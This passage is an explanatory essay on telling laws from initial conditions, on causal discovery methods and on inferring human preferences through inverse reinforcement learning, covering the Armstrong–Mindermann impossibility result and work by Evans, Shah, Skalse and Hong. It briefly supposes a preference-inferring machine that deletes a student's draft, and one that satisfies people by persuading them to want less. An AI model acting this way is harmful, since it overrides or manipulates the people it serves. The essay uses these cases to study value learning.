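This table has no entry for 5, so we cannot use it to work out what would have followed a start of 5. We could add an entry that sends 5 to any number, and the table would still fit the history.

Simplicity is more useful here than it was for whole histories. If the series had 1,000 numbers, the table would need 999 entries, while "double" would stay the same length. A rule such as "double the numbers in this series and repeat any others" is much shorter than the table but still longer than "double".

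A lookup table can be a good law. Suppose each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible inputs, so the complete law is a table with eight entries. A record of 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps contains about a million uses of the law and may well include every input many times. If so, we can fill in the whole table and work out what would have followed any starting pattern, including those that never occurred. The complete state of the row may never repeat, but its small parts do, and the same is true of the physical world.

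If some inputs never occur, the gaps remain. For models whose variables are all 0 or 1, Khanzadeh and colleagues count 2ᵐ different sets of laws that fit the data equally well when m entries are missing. More observation fills in the entries for rare inputs, but not for inputs that never occur when the system is left alone. If our row of cells never contains three black cells together, we can't learn what three black cells would do by watching the row.

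### Restarting the system

We can fill such a gap by creating the missing case. If we start a new dish with 5 cells, the rules we have considered make different predictions:

| Rule | Prediction for a start of 5 |
|---|---|
| Double each time | 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 |
| Add 3, then 6, then 12, then 24 | 5, 8, 14, 26, 50 |
| Double if the start is 3; otherwise repeat the start | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Lookup table from the first run | None |

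If the dish goes from 5 to 10 to 20, we can reject the second and third rules. Someone could keep the third by changing it to "double if the start is 3 or 5", and could add the new steps to the lookup table. Experiments alone cannot stop this patching, because the all-laws model can always be changed to fit another result. But each patch makes the rule longer, and the patched rules did not predict the result in advance.

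Finding the laws can also take several experiments. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that when each result is a yes or a no, separating N models that disagree takes at least log₂ N experiments in the worst case. With three entries missing from the table for the row of cells, there are eight possible laws, so we may need three experiments.

Participants in the 2019 exchange disagreed about whether restarting the system at 5 shows what would have happened if it had started at 5. One argued that we can carry out a counterfactual as an experiment and use the result to separate laws from conditions, since every experiment answers a "what if" question. Kokotajlo objected that an experiment shows only what actually happens. "Counterfactual" means contrary to fact, and once we have done the experiment, its starting point is a fact. The other participant replied that it was counterfactual beforehand.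 Kokotajlo answered that the same would then be true of everything that happens, with or without an experiment.

Kokotajlo is right about the word. Suppose we start a dish with 3 cells on Monday and another with 5 on Tuesday. Tuesday's dish does not change what happened on Monday, so "if Monday's dish had started with 5" is still contrary to fact. But Tuesday's result can be excellent evidence about Monday's dish if the law and any other conditions that affect growth, such as temperature, were the same in both runs. Tuesday's result is then what L gives for a start of 5, which is also the answer to the question about Monday.

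We can check this assumption to some extent. If we start a third dish with 3 cells on Tuesday and it repeats Monday's numbers, it becomes less likely that something changed overnight. We can also alternate the starting numbers over many days, so that we do not mistake a slow change in the laboratory for an effect of the starting number. These checks do not prove that the law was the same. We could not run them at all if the growth of the cells depended on the complete state of the universe, because nobody can set up such a state. The participant who defended experiments conceded this. Experiments may also leave a single past case unsettled when hidden conditions vary from run to run, as the trial in which half of each group died showed.

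### Looking for relations that stay the same

Often we can't restart a system, but we can observe it in several places or periods. An autonomous relation should hold when other parts of the system change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this into a procedure for identifying causes by searching for relations that stay the same when circumstances change.

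They call each set of circumstances an *environment*. It could be a laboratory condition, a region or a year. Their basic method assumes that an outcome Y depends on its direct causes through one linear equation with the same coefficients in every environment. The leftover influences on Y must also have the same distribution everywhere and be independent of those causes. Everything else about the environments may differ, and we don't need to know what made them differ. *Invariant causal prediction* then works as follows:

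1. List every set of variables that might be the direct causes of Y, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the relation between those variables and Y is the same in all the environments. Discard the set if it is not.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining set.

For example, suppose that homework raises exam scores and that scores lead to praise from a teacher:

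- Score = Homework + U
- Praise = Score + V

U and V are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Homework also has mean 0, but its variance is 1 in one school and 4 in another. We pretend not to know the equations and look for the causes of the score.

| Variables used to predict the score | First school | Second school | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of score 2 | Variance of score 5 | No |
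| Praise | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.83 | No |
| Homework | Slope 1, leftover variance 1 | Slope 1, leftover variance 1 | Yes |
| Homework and praise | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5, leftover variance 0.5 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5, leftover variance 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets remain, and homework is the only variable in both, so the method reports homework as a cause. Praise is not a cause, and the method leaves it out, even though praise helps to predict the score and predictions from homework and praise together are equally reliable in both schools.

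The guarantee follows from step 3. The method reports only variables that belong to every set it keeps, so it can report a false cause only if it has discarded the set of true direct causes. If the tests wrongly discard that set at most 5% of the time, the probability that all the reported variables are true direct causes is at least 95%. This holds however many sets the method tests.

The guarantee does not promise that the method will find anything. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method reports no causes. Adding environments can reveal more causes, but only if they differ in useful ways. Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes that cancel:

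- B = −A + noise
- Y = A + B + noise

If A and the noise in B have the same distribution, then Y has the same distribution whether we leave the system alone, set A to 0 or set B to 0. So the empty set passes in all three environments, even though A and B both cause Y. Separate experiments that set each variable to a value other than its average would be enough to identify both causes.

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method's answer easily collapses to the empty set when the interventions are not varied enough. According to *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026), more recent methods also generally need sufficiently varied interventions to guarantee that they recover the direct causes.

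Environments that change the outcome's own law are a more serious problem. If the second school marks exams differently, the relation between homework and scores changes, and the test may discard the true cause. Often no set of variables will then pass, and the method will identify no causes. But a wrong set could pass by accident, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Hidden common causes can also make the basic method fail, although Peters and colleagues give a version that allows for them when the environments do not affect the hidden variables.

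The search is also hard, because 13 candidate variables already give 8,192 sets to test. Gu and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any non-empty set gives the same useful linear prediction in two environments is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm is always fast. One shortcut is to add one variable at a time and keep those that make the relation more stable, but this can miss true causes. In a case traced in *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), it failed because one of the two true causes, taken alone, raised the instability score from 0.1617 with no variables to 0.1663. A search that looks only one step ahead would therefore never reach the pair.

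Peters and colleagues tested their method on measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The data included 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The researchers treated ordinary and altered yeast as two environments and looked for genes that affect other genes. They checked each prediction against a strain they had left out of the analysis, counting it as correct if removing the supposed cause pushed the other gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. Six of the eight predictions (75%) were correct, compared with about 9% of random guesses. None of the other methods they tried got more than two of its top eight right. The success rate of their own method fell when they loosened their requirement for how well the models had to fit, with nine of 21 predictions correct.

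Searching for stable relations can make ordinary prediction worse. Gu and colleagues describe a program that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Suppose 95% of the animals in one set of photographs stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, but only 70% do in another set. Because the link between animal and background varies, a method that searches for stable relations ignores the background and uses body shape. This helps with photographs of cows on sand, but it discards useful evidence wherever most cows are on grass.

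### Changing the conditions and keeping the laws

Environments can also rule out one degenerate model of a history, but not another. If we treat runs of the number system that start at 3, 5 and 7 as three environments, the all-laws model fails because it needs a different law for each run. The all-conditions model passes because "return the conditions unchanged" is the same law in every run.

We can still reject the all-conditions model if we assume that the background variables are independent of one another, as is common in causal modelling. In that model, the five numbers in a run are five background variables. But the second number is twice the first in every run, so these variables are not independent. We need several runs to see this, because we can't tell from one run whether a 3 followed by a 6 is a coincidence.

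Changes in the background can settle counterfactuals that experiments in one environment cannot. When U is a fair coin, no experiment on X and Y distinguishes the no-effect model, Y = U, from the reversal model, Y = X xor U. Suppose the same law holds in a second environment, where U is 1 in 70% of cases. Experiments there can distinguish the models even if we never observe U. Under the no-effect model, Y is 1 in 70% of cases for both values of X, while under the reversal model, Y is 1 in 70% of cases when X = 0 and 30% when X = 1.

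*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves a far more general result for continuous variables. It starts from one environment and adds others with the same equations but different distributions of the background variables. When we compare how probable the same observation is in two environments, the part of the formula that depends only on the equations cancels. Combining two such comparisons shows which variables come first in the causal order. Three sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the causal diagram, the equations (apart from harmless changes such as rescaling) and every counterfactual.

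The result requires strong assumptions. The diagram must have no loops and no hidden common causes, and the observed variables must determine the values of all the background variables. Every background variable must also change its distribution from one environment to another. Most importantly, the environments must differ in their conditions and not in their laws, and anyone using the method has to justify that assumption from knowledge of the system. Montagna and Locatello tested their method only on synthetic data.

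### Conditions that carry no information about the laws

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, propose a principle that makes sense even for a single history. If whatever prepares a system's initial state does so independently of the law, the state and the law should share no information.

They measure shared information using Kolmogorov complexity. For a state s and a law D,

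I(s : D) = K(s) + K(D) − K(s, D).

I(s : D) is the number of bits we save by describing s and D together. If s is a million coin tosses, we save nothing when D is unrelated to them and about a million bits when D contains a copy of them. The principle is that I(s : D) = 0, ignoring a fixed number of bits, as in all the formulas that follow.

One consequence is an arrow of time. Suppose D is one-to-one, so we can run it backwards as well as forwards. Let K(s | D\*) be the number of bits needed to describe s given the shortest program for D.

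1. Since s and D share no information, having D does not shorten the description of s, so K(s) = K(s | D\*).
2. Anyone who has D can calculate the final state D(s) from s, and s from D(s), so K(s | D\*) = K(D(s) | D\*).
3. Having extra information never makes a description longer, so K(D(s) | D\*) ≤ K(D(s)).

Together these steps give K(s) ≤ K(D(s)), so the final state is at least as complex as the initial one. Janzing and colleagues follow earlier work in treating the complexity of a system's exact state as its entropy, a measure of disorder. With entropy defined this way, the inequality is a form of the law that entropy does not decrease.

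For example, a gas on a grid of 128 by 128 cells might start with its particles filling a block of 64 by 32 cells in one corner. We can describe this state with little more than the size of the block, which takes 6 + 5 = 11 bits. Once the 2,048 particles have spread out, a typical arrangement takes about 8,900 bits to describe. The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so they also allow scattered particles to gather in the corner. But the scattered state would have to be arranged to suit those laws, and so would contain information about them. The arrow of time comes from assuming that the initial state is independent of the laws, without assuming the same of the final state.

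The same reasoning can help us tell causes from effects. If X causes Y, the distribution of X should contain no information about the law that turns X into Y, but the distribution of Y may contain information about the law that turns Y back into X. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with particles that bounce off an uneven wall. Suppose a particle approaching at height x, between 0 and 1, returns at height y = x², and the starting heights are spread evenly. Half the particles start below 0.5, so half return below 0.25, and the returning particles bunch near the bottom.

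Suppose we see only the pairs of heights and have to work out which came first. If x came first, the law is y = x², and the even spread of x shows no pattern related to it. If y came first, the law is x = √y. Its slope at height y is 1/(2√y), which is also the density of particles there. The particles would therefore have had to bunch exactly where the law is steep, even though the law is unrelated to how they are spread. It is more plausible that x came first.

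Janzing and colleagues discuss a test that turns this into a number. For a law f that increases from 0 to 1, the test averages the logarithm of f's slope over the distribution of the supposed cause. A negative average supports that direction, and a positive one counts against it. Here the average is −0.31 for x causing y and +0.31 for y causing x.

The test can go wrong if someone aimed the particles with the shape of the wall in mind, because the starting heights would then contain information about the law. In other cases, such as the homework model, the data contain no clue about which variable is the cause. A linear law with independent noise added can fit the data in both directions only if the variables follow bell curves, and in the homework model they all do.

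### Testing independence on the degenerate models

The principle does not appear to exclude the degenerate models, because the information that two objects share cannot exceed the information in either of them. In the all-laws model, the conditions are empty, so they share no information with the law. In the all-conditions model, the law is "return the input", which takes only a few bits, so it can share almost no information with the conditions. The doubling model also satisfies the principle.

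The same is true of behaviour. The indifferent pair has an empty reward function, and the greedy pair's planner is a short loop. In the negated pair, the planner and reward function share about as much information as they do in the intended pair, since reversing the signs takes only a few bits.

The independence principle can rule out some rigged laws that fall between these extremes. Suppose a doubling series starts from N, a random 1,000-digit number, and the proposed law is "double if the start is N; otherwise repeat the start". This law contains a copy of N, so it shares about 3,300 bits with the condition. Nobody who wrote the law without knowing the start would have included that number. If the start is 3 instead, the corresponding law shares only a bit or two with the condition, which is too little to detect.

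The patchwork pair, which uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others, might also fail. Its planner and reward function each record part of the same person's behaviour, so they probably share a lot of information. We could therefore require both parts of a pair to have substantial content and to share no information. But the intended pair might not pass either. Janzing and colleagues assume that nothing about the law influenced the choice of the initial state, whereas a person's wants and ways of pursuing them develop together in one brain.

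### Many uses of a law, one use of a planner

The participant who described laws as functions from events to later events also pointed out that people are a harder case, because we observe many inputs and outputs of a physical law but not of a person's planner. The planner takes a reward function as input and returns a policy. We see only that one policy and never the reward function.

| | Law of physics | Planner |
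|---|---|---|
| Input | Current state | Reward function |
| Output | Next state | Policy |
| Inputs we observe | Many | None |
| Outputs we observe | Many | One |

We see a person act thousands of times, but each action is an example of the policy, not of the planner. Watching someone order lunch every day tells us what they order in each situation, just as watching the row of cells tells us what follows each pattern. This helps us fill in π, which Armstrong and Mindermann already assume we know completely, but π = p(R) is still only one example of what the planner p does.

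The planner therefore poses the same problem as the number system would if we could not split its history into steps. Any planner that returns π for the true reward function fits the data, whatever it would return for other reward functions. To run the equivalent of restarting the number system at 5, we would have to give the same person a different reward function, leave their planner unchanged and watch what they did.

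Although people's wants change, we can't get this experiment just by watching their choices. Someone who orders fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday could be using one planner with two reward functions. But the same orders also fit a single reward function that values fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday, or a person who wanted fish both times and made a mistake on Tuesday. With the dish of cells, we could count the 5 cells before we saw what they became. To count Tuesday's lunch as a second use of the planner, we would need to know that the person's wants had changed and their way of pursuing them had not, and we can't learn that from their orders.

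## Adding assumptions to infer what people want

You cannot tell from a list of lunch orders whether a person's wants changed between Monday and Tuesday or the person made a mistake. Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their impossibility result applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share some beliefs that they did not learn from behaviour and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. Beliefs of this kind about what counts as a goal or a mistake are *normative assumptions*. Examples are "people mostly do what is good for them" and "people who say they regret something usually do".

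### Choosing well, with some noise

The most common normative assumption in IRL is that people choose well apart from random slips. In its usual form, known as *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and then choosing as well as possible, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. The person chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. The planner now returns a probability for each action instead of a single action.

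The formula turns frequencies into strengths of preference. If β is 1 and someone chooses tea over coffee three times out of four, the reward for tea must be higher than the reward for coffee by ln 3, or about 1.1. The assumption also rules out the indifferent, anti-greedy and negated pairs, because someone who chooses fairly well cannot be indifferent to everything or usually pick what they hate. It does not rule out the greedy pair's reward function, which gives the highest reward to whatever the person does, because a near-perfect planner with that reward function would produce the same behaviour.

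A mistake that someone keeps making therefore looks like something they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Suppose an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and thinks it equally likely that, for this person, the utility of smoking is 1 higher or 1 lower than that of not smoking. Each day of smoking multiplies the odds that the person prefers smoking by about 2.7. After ten days the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and they keep rising as long as the person fails to quit.

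### A known kind of mistake

Evans and colleagues avoid this by specifying the kind of mistake but not its strength. They use *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person would rather wait the extra day. The larger k is, the more strongly the person favors whatever is close.

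In one of their examples, someone walking to lunch passes up a nearby doughnut shop, heads for a vegetarian café, and then stops at a second branch of the doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the first shop is 2 minutes from the start, the second is 3 and the café is 5, and a doughnut is worth 6. Suppose also that the walker is *naive*, meaning that they do not foresee changing their mind. Then the café must have felt better than the nearer doughnut at the start, but by the second shop the doughnut must have felt better than a café 2 minutes further on.

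| Strength of discounting (k) | Values of the café that fit the walk |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 10.5 to 12 |
| 1 | 12 to 18 |
| 2 | 13.2 to 30 |

Without discounting, only a random slip could explain this walk. With discounting, the café must be worth more to the walker than the doughnut, even though the walker ate the doughnut. We can't tell from the walk how much more, because the stronger the walker's pull towards nearby things, the more the café could be worth.

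Evans and colleagues' model treats k, the values of the restaurants, how noisily the walker chooses, which restaurants the walker thinks are open, and whether the walker foresees temptation as unknown. It starts with a range of possibilities for each and updates them all together. In one test it was given three walks. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and the third reached the café by a detour that avoided one. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model that did not allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. Both figures are close to even, and their similarity suggests that the model resembles how people judge such cases. It does not show that either judgment was correct, because the walker was imaginary and had no known preference to check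 against.

Specifying one bias also does not rule out other explanations. Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a single walk without telling them what the walker knew. People cited false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, the walker may not have known that the nearer shop was open, or may have liked the second one better.

If we understand a person's bias, we can learn more about what they want than if they planned well. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so an observer can tell where that reward is.

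But specifying the wrong bias can be worse than specifying none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights because the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes that the student's only bias is hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

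### Learning the planner from known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. We normally see only one output of a person's planner and never its input, which is what the person wants. If we already know what the person wants in some tasks, we can learn the planner from many pairs of inputs and outputs, then use it to infer the rewards in other tasks. This requires the person to plan in the same way in both sets of tasks.

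They tested the idea on simulated walkers in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The 12 kinds of walker included ones that were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, with and without random noise. A neural network that can imitate planning methods learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. A second method used no known rewards but assumed that the walkers were close to optimal. It started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit all 8,000 policies.

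The researchers then computed the optimal plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available true reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the walkers' moves after the walls changed.

| Method | True reward earned, average over all walkers | Moves predicted, optimal walker |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
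| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row shows what happens without the normative assumption. Learning both the planner and the reward from scratch gave the best predictions, but the inferred rewards were almost useless because nothing in the training favoured a planner that pursues its reward over one that avoids it.

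When the walker was optimal, an exact planning formula earned 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues still judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of a learned planner's flexibility. But the same formula earned only 8.7% when the walker was Boltzmann-rational, and it averaged 71.9% over all 12 walkers, less than either learning method.

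These were small networks from 2019. Better ones could reduce the approximation error, but the method would still need known rewards. In a simulation the researchers set the rewards, but with real people somebody has to decide what a person wants in the training tasks. A person may also plan differently in different tasks, as when a chess player who looks many moves ahead is bad at saving for retirement.

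### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No assumed planner will match a real person exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to determine which errors are harmless. Let f be the planner that a method assumes, g the person's real planner and R the person's real reward function. With unlimited data, the method sees g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that explains it:

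f(R′) = g(R).

The assumed planner is *robust* to the real one if R′ is always equivalent to R. One standard of equivalence is that both reward functions have the same best policies. A stricter one is that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions meet the stricter standard exactly when we can turn one into the other with some combination of three changes:

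- **Scaling:** multiply every reward by the same positive number.
- **Redistribution:** move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.
- **Potential shaping:** give each state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the weight on rewards one step later.

Potential shaping adds a reward or penalty when a person enters a state and reverses it when they leave. Over a whole path, these changes cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state.

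They show that if f would find an equivalent reward function when correct, then it is robust to a different planner g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that always turns a reward function into an equivalent one. The real person must therefore behave as the assumed planner would with an equivalent reward function.

If a Boltzmann-rational person's β is 2 and we assume it is 1, they behave as if every reward were twice as large. This error is harmless because it only scales the rewards. But suppose the person who watches TV before a deadline chooses noisily and still counts only a fifth of the reward of work. They then behave like a Boltzmann-rational person for whom work is worth 0.2 instead of 1. This error is harmful because it puts watching TV on both days at the top of the ranking. Seeing less of the behaviour cannot help, since Skalse and Abate prove that a method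 that goes wrong with the full policy also goes wrong with anything calculated from that policy.

By this standard, even a small change in the ranking counts as a failure. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how large the error in the reward can be. They described a reward function by a list of numbers, θ, and chose the θ that made the observed actions most probable under the assumed planner.

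Their first result is discouraging. In any environment with a continuous range of actions, and for any set of observations, there is a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed planner's but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. To prove this, they alter the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen by chance.

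The second result rules out such people by requiring that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least some constant c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Halving the divergence between the assumed planner and the person halves the limit on the error.

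The error in the inferred reward depends heavily on c. Suppose θ is how much more someone values A than B, and the assumed planner chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). One person has θ = 0 but, out of habit, chooses A 55% of the time instead of 50%, so the method infers θ = 0.2. Another has θ = 5 and should choose A 99.3% of the time, but habit raises this to 99.75%, so the method infers θ = 6. The second person departs less from the assumed planner, but the error in the reward is five times as large. When a choice is nearly certain, big differences in reward have little effect on behaviour, so c is small.

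In experiments with grid mazes and the game Lunar Lander, using simulated biases and data from real players, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the planner did not lead to large errors in the reward. They took this as a reason to keep improving models of human behaviour. Their theory assumes that the correct planner would identify θ uniquely, so it does not address whether degenerate pairs fit the data. It also measures only the error in θ, not the effects on people. As they acknowledge, a small error in the reward can cause a large loss in some environments.

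### What-if questions that do not need the exact reward

Sometimes an ambiguous reward is good enough. Economists use models of *dynamic discrete choice* to describe people or firms that look ahead as they repeatedly choose from a short list of actions. These models usually assume that the chooser plans well apart from random shocks, and that the economist knows how actions lead to states, how the shocks are distributed and how heavily the chooser discounts the future. Even with these assumptions, many reward functions that differ by potential shaping fit the same choices.

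A shopkeeper decides each year whether to be open, and values a pound next year at 0.9 of a pound now. Here are two accounts of the shop's finances, both of which leave out random shocks.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shop | −20 | −65 |
| Each further year open | 5 | 10 |
| Closing the shop | 0 | 50 |
| Staying closed | 0 | 0 |

In the second account the owner buys a building and can sell it later. We get this account from the first by potential shaping, with Φ = −50 for an open shop and 0 for a closed one. If the shop is open, every plan is worth 50 more in the second account. For example, staying open for one more year and then closing is worth 5 in the first account and 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 in the second. Because the differences between plans are the same in both accounts, the owner makes the same choices, and we can't use any record of openings and closures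 to tell the accounts apart.

If the government taxed open shops, the tax would lower the reward for staying open by the same known amount in both accounts, so the differences between plans would still match. Both accounts predict that the owner will close if a permanent tax exceeds 5 a year, so this counterfactual is identifiable even though the reward is not.

Now suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a flood destroys an open shop and leaves nothing to sell. In the first account, the owner stays open because closing brings in nothing. In the second, the owner closes because selling now brings in 50, while staying open one more year and then selling is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 = 46. The accounts now disagree because the flood changes how actions lead to states, and the shaping cancelled out only while an open shop was certain to remain open until the owner closed it.

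The economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues have studied in general which counterfactuals can be answered despite this ambiguity. Economists often resolve it by setting one unknown payoff, such as the value of closing, to zero. This assumption doesn't affect the answer about the tax, but it can make the answer about the flood wrong.

The same distinction applies to a machine designed to help. Potential shaping does not change which policy is best, so under present conditions the machine would give the owner the same advice on either account. The advice could differ once floods became possible. All of this assumes the owner's planner is known. If the owner might be choosing badly in some unknown way, every reward function again fits the owner's choices.

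### Taking people's word for it

A commenter in the 2019 exchange argued that an account of a person should also fit what the person says about their wants and mistakes, such as an admission that it would be more rational to exercise than to watch TV. The commenter thought this would rule out the degenerate pairs.

In the deadline example, suppose the person says before the deadline, "I should be working." If we believe them, watching TV before the deadline is a mistake. This excludes the indifferent and greedy pairs, under which the person never makes mistakes, and the negated pair, under which watching TV then is the right choice. The anti-greedy pair remains possible until the person adds that they are happy to watch TV on free days.

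Armstrong replied that a remark is an act, and that we can use it as evidence only if we know whether the speaker is telling the truth. The policy already includes everything the person would say, so the degenerate pairs also fit the person's remarks. Under the greedy pair, the person says "I should be working" because they want to say those words. Under the negated pair, they want to mislead us about what they want, but are so bad at it that they tell the truth. To reject these accounts, we need a rule for inferring wants from words, and we cannot get that rule from the words themselves.

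The commenter was right that speech helps, provided that we add a rule such as "believe what people say about their own mistakes." This rule is easy to state and rules out many explanations of their behavior. But people lie, and they don't notice some of their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn against adopting people's own view of their rationality, because even the order of the questions can change it. A machine that took every statement at face value could also satisfy people by persuading them to want less.

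### Looking inside the agent

Theorem 1 is about what an agent does, so evidence about *how* it decides might avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player named Alice. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Only an opponent with the other two tens can beat her. If her opponent Bob had a random hand, the chance that he held them would be 1 in 990, but he has been betting very confidently.

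Alice can fold or call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to put him in a good mood by losing. She may also expect to win, judging by the cards, or expect to lose, judging by Bob's manner.

| Basis for her estimate | Wants to win | Wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The cards | Calls | Folds |
| Bob's confidence | Folds | Calls |

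If she calls, she may want money and trust the cards, or she may want Bob to win and trust his confidence. If we could read her algorithm, we could see which estimate it uses and whether she calls when that estimate is high or low.

We would ordinarily find out what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she glimpses Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts this, but points out that it assumes she is a normal human being. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly as one that wants money would.

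Reading the algorithm is harder than the table suggests. A programmer may have named a number "chance of winning", but the name doesn't prove that the number measures it. *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* raises this problem. If the number depends only on how confident Bob looks, Alice might be treating his confidence as a sign of good cards or of a bluff, and the two readings lead to opposite conclusions about what she wants. We would have better evidence that the number measures her chance of winning if it also rose when her own cards were better, or if she corrected it in the right direction after Bob showed his hand.

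Inferring what an agent wants is even harder when the agent learns badly. The same post describes a word game in which Alice has to guess which card her teammate's clue refers to. Her model of how he connects words is wrong and gets worse with every round, which could mean that she is trying to lose. If that model is part of a larger one that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it is more natural to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

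Armstrong hopes to apply this to people. He suggests that we often picture a situation, real or imagined, and mentally label some outcomes as better than others, and that these labels are the raw material of preferences. He acknowledges that treating them that way is itself a normative assumption. A critic of the first Alice post added that when you imagine what a friend wants, your brain contains a model of your friend with its own labels, and somebody has to decide that those are not your wants. Somebody also has to decide whether reflexes express values. The critic expected most neuroscientists to say that they would still be unable to identify such models in ten years, and Armstrong agreed that using neuroscience in this way was close to science fiction. Even so, the critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other way of learning values.

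### Would a few simple constraints be enough?

Another critic thought that Armstrong had made too much of one failure. Occam's razor was only one obvious constraint, and others might work. The critic proposed to collect examples of things people do and things they don't do, and to look for the planner and reward function with the best total score on four tests:

1. The planner and reward function together predict what people do.
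2. The reward function by itself gives high values to what people do and low values to what they don't.
3. The planner is simple.
4. The reward function is simple.

The first and last tests would count most.

In the deadline example, the second test adds up the rewards of what the person did and subtracts the rewards of what they did not do. The true reward function scores 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 − 0 = −0.2, and the negated one scores 0.2. The negated pair scores higher because the person's one mistake loses more reward than their one good choice gains. With two free days for every deadline, the true reward function would score 0.3 and the negated one −0.3. Using the test therefore means assuming that good choices outweigh mistakes, which is a version of near-rationality.

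The greedy pair gets the best possible score on the second test, and the indifferent pair does on the fourth. To find anything in between, we have to choose how much each test counts. That choice determines how often the method treats a strange action as a mistake rather than an unusual taste. The proposal may well work for some choice of weights, but we can't learn which ones from behaviour.

Armstrong did not think the problem was hopeless either. He called it "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already make similar assumptions about one another and a machine could learn to use them. A reader objected that the methods people use to infer wants are no easier to identify than the wants themselves. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either task was insoluble. He also saw an advantage in learning the methods, because the same methods can be applied to everybody,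 whereas one person's values apply only to that person. The reader also worried that people misjudge each other. A machine that copied our judgements would need to know when we would change our minds after more thought.

### Preferences as a stance

Copying human judgement makes most sense if there is no further fact for the machine to find. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong argues that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. The interpretation feels like a fact because evolution gave us similar machinery for empathy, so we interpret each other in much the same way.

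People used to explain storms the same way they explain each other. "Thor is angry" is simple to a human brain, but a full description of an angry god would be far more complex than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong thinks our ordinary account of each other's wants is simple in the same way. A machine without human empathy could predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational, and he says this conclusion would not be wrong.

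A commenter named Veedrac disagreed, saying that he or she prefers a happy life to one of pure agony and that anyone who denies this has made a factual mistake. On this view, the impossibility result is about the numbers we use to represent preferences. We could also represent temperature on a scale that gives hotter things lower numbers, and a machine that maximised those numbers would make everything colder, but heat would not become a matter of interpretation. Veedrac added that an observer who fully understood conscious experience would see that people like some things and dislike others.

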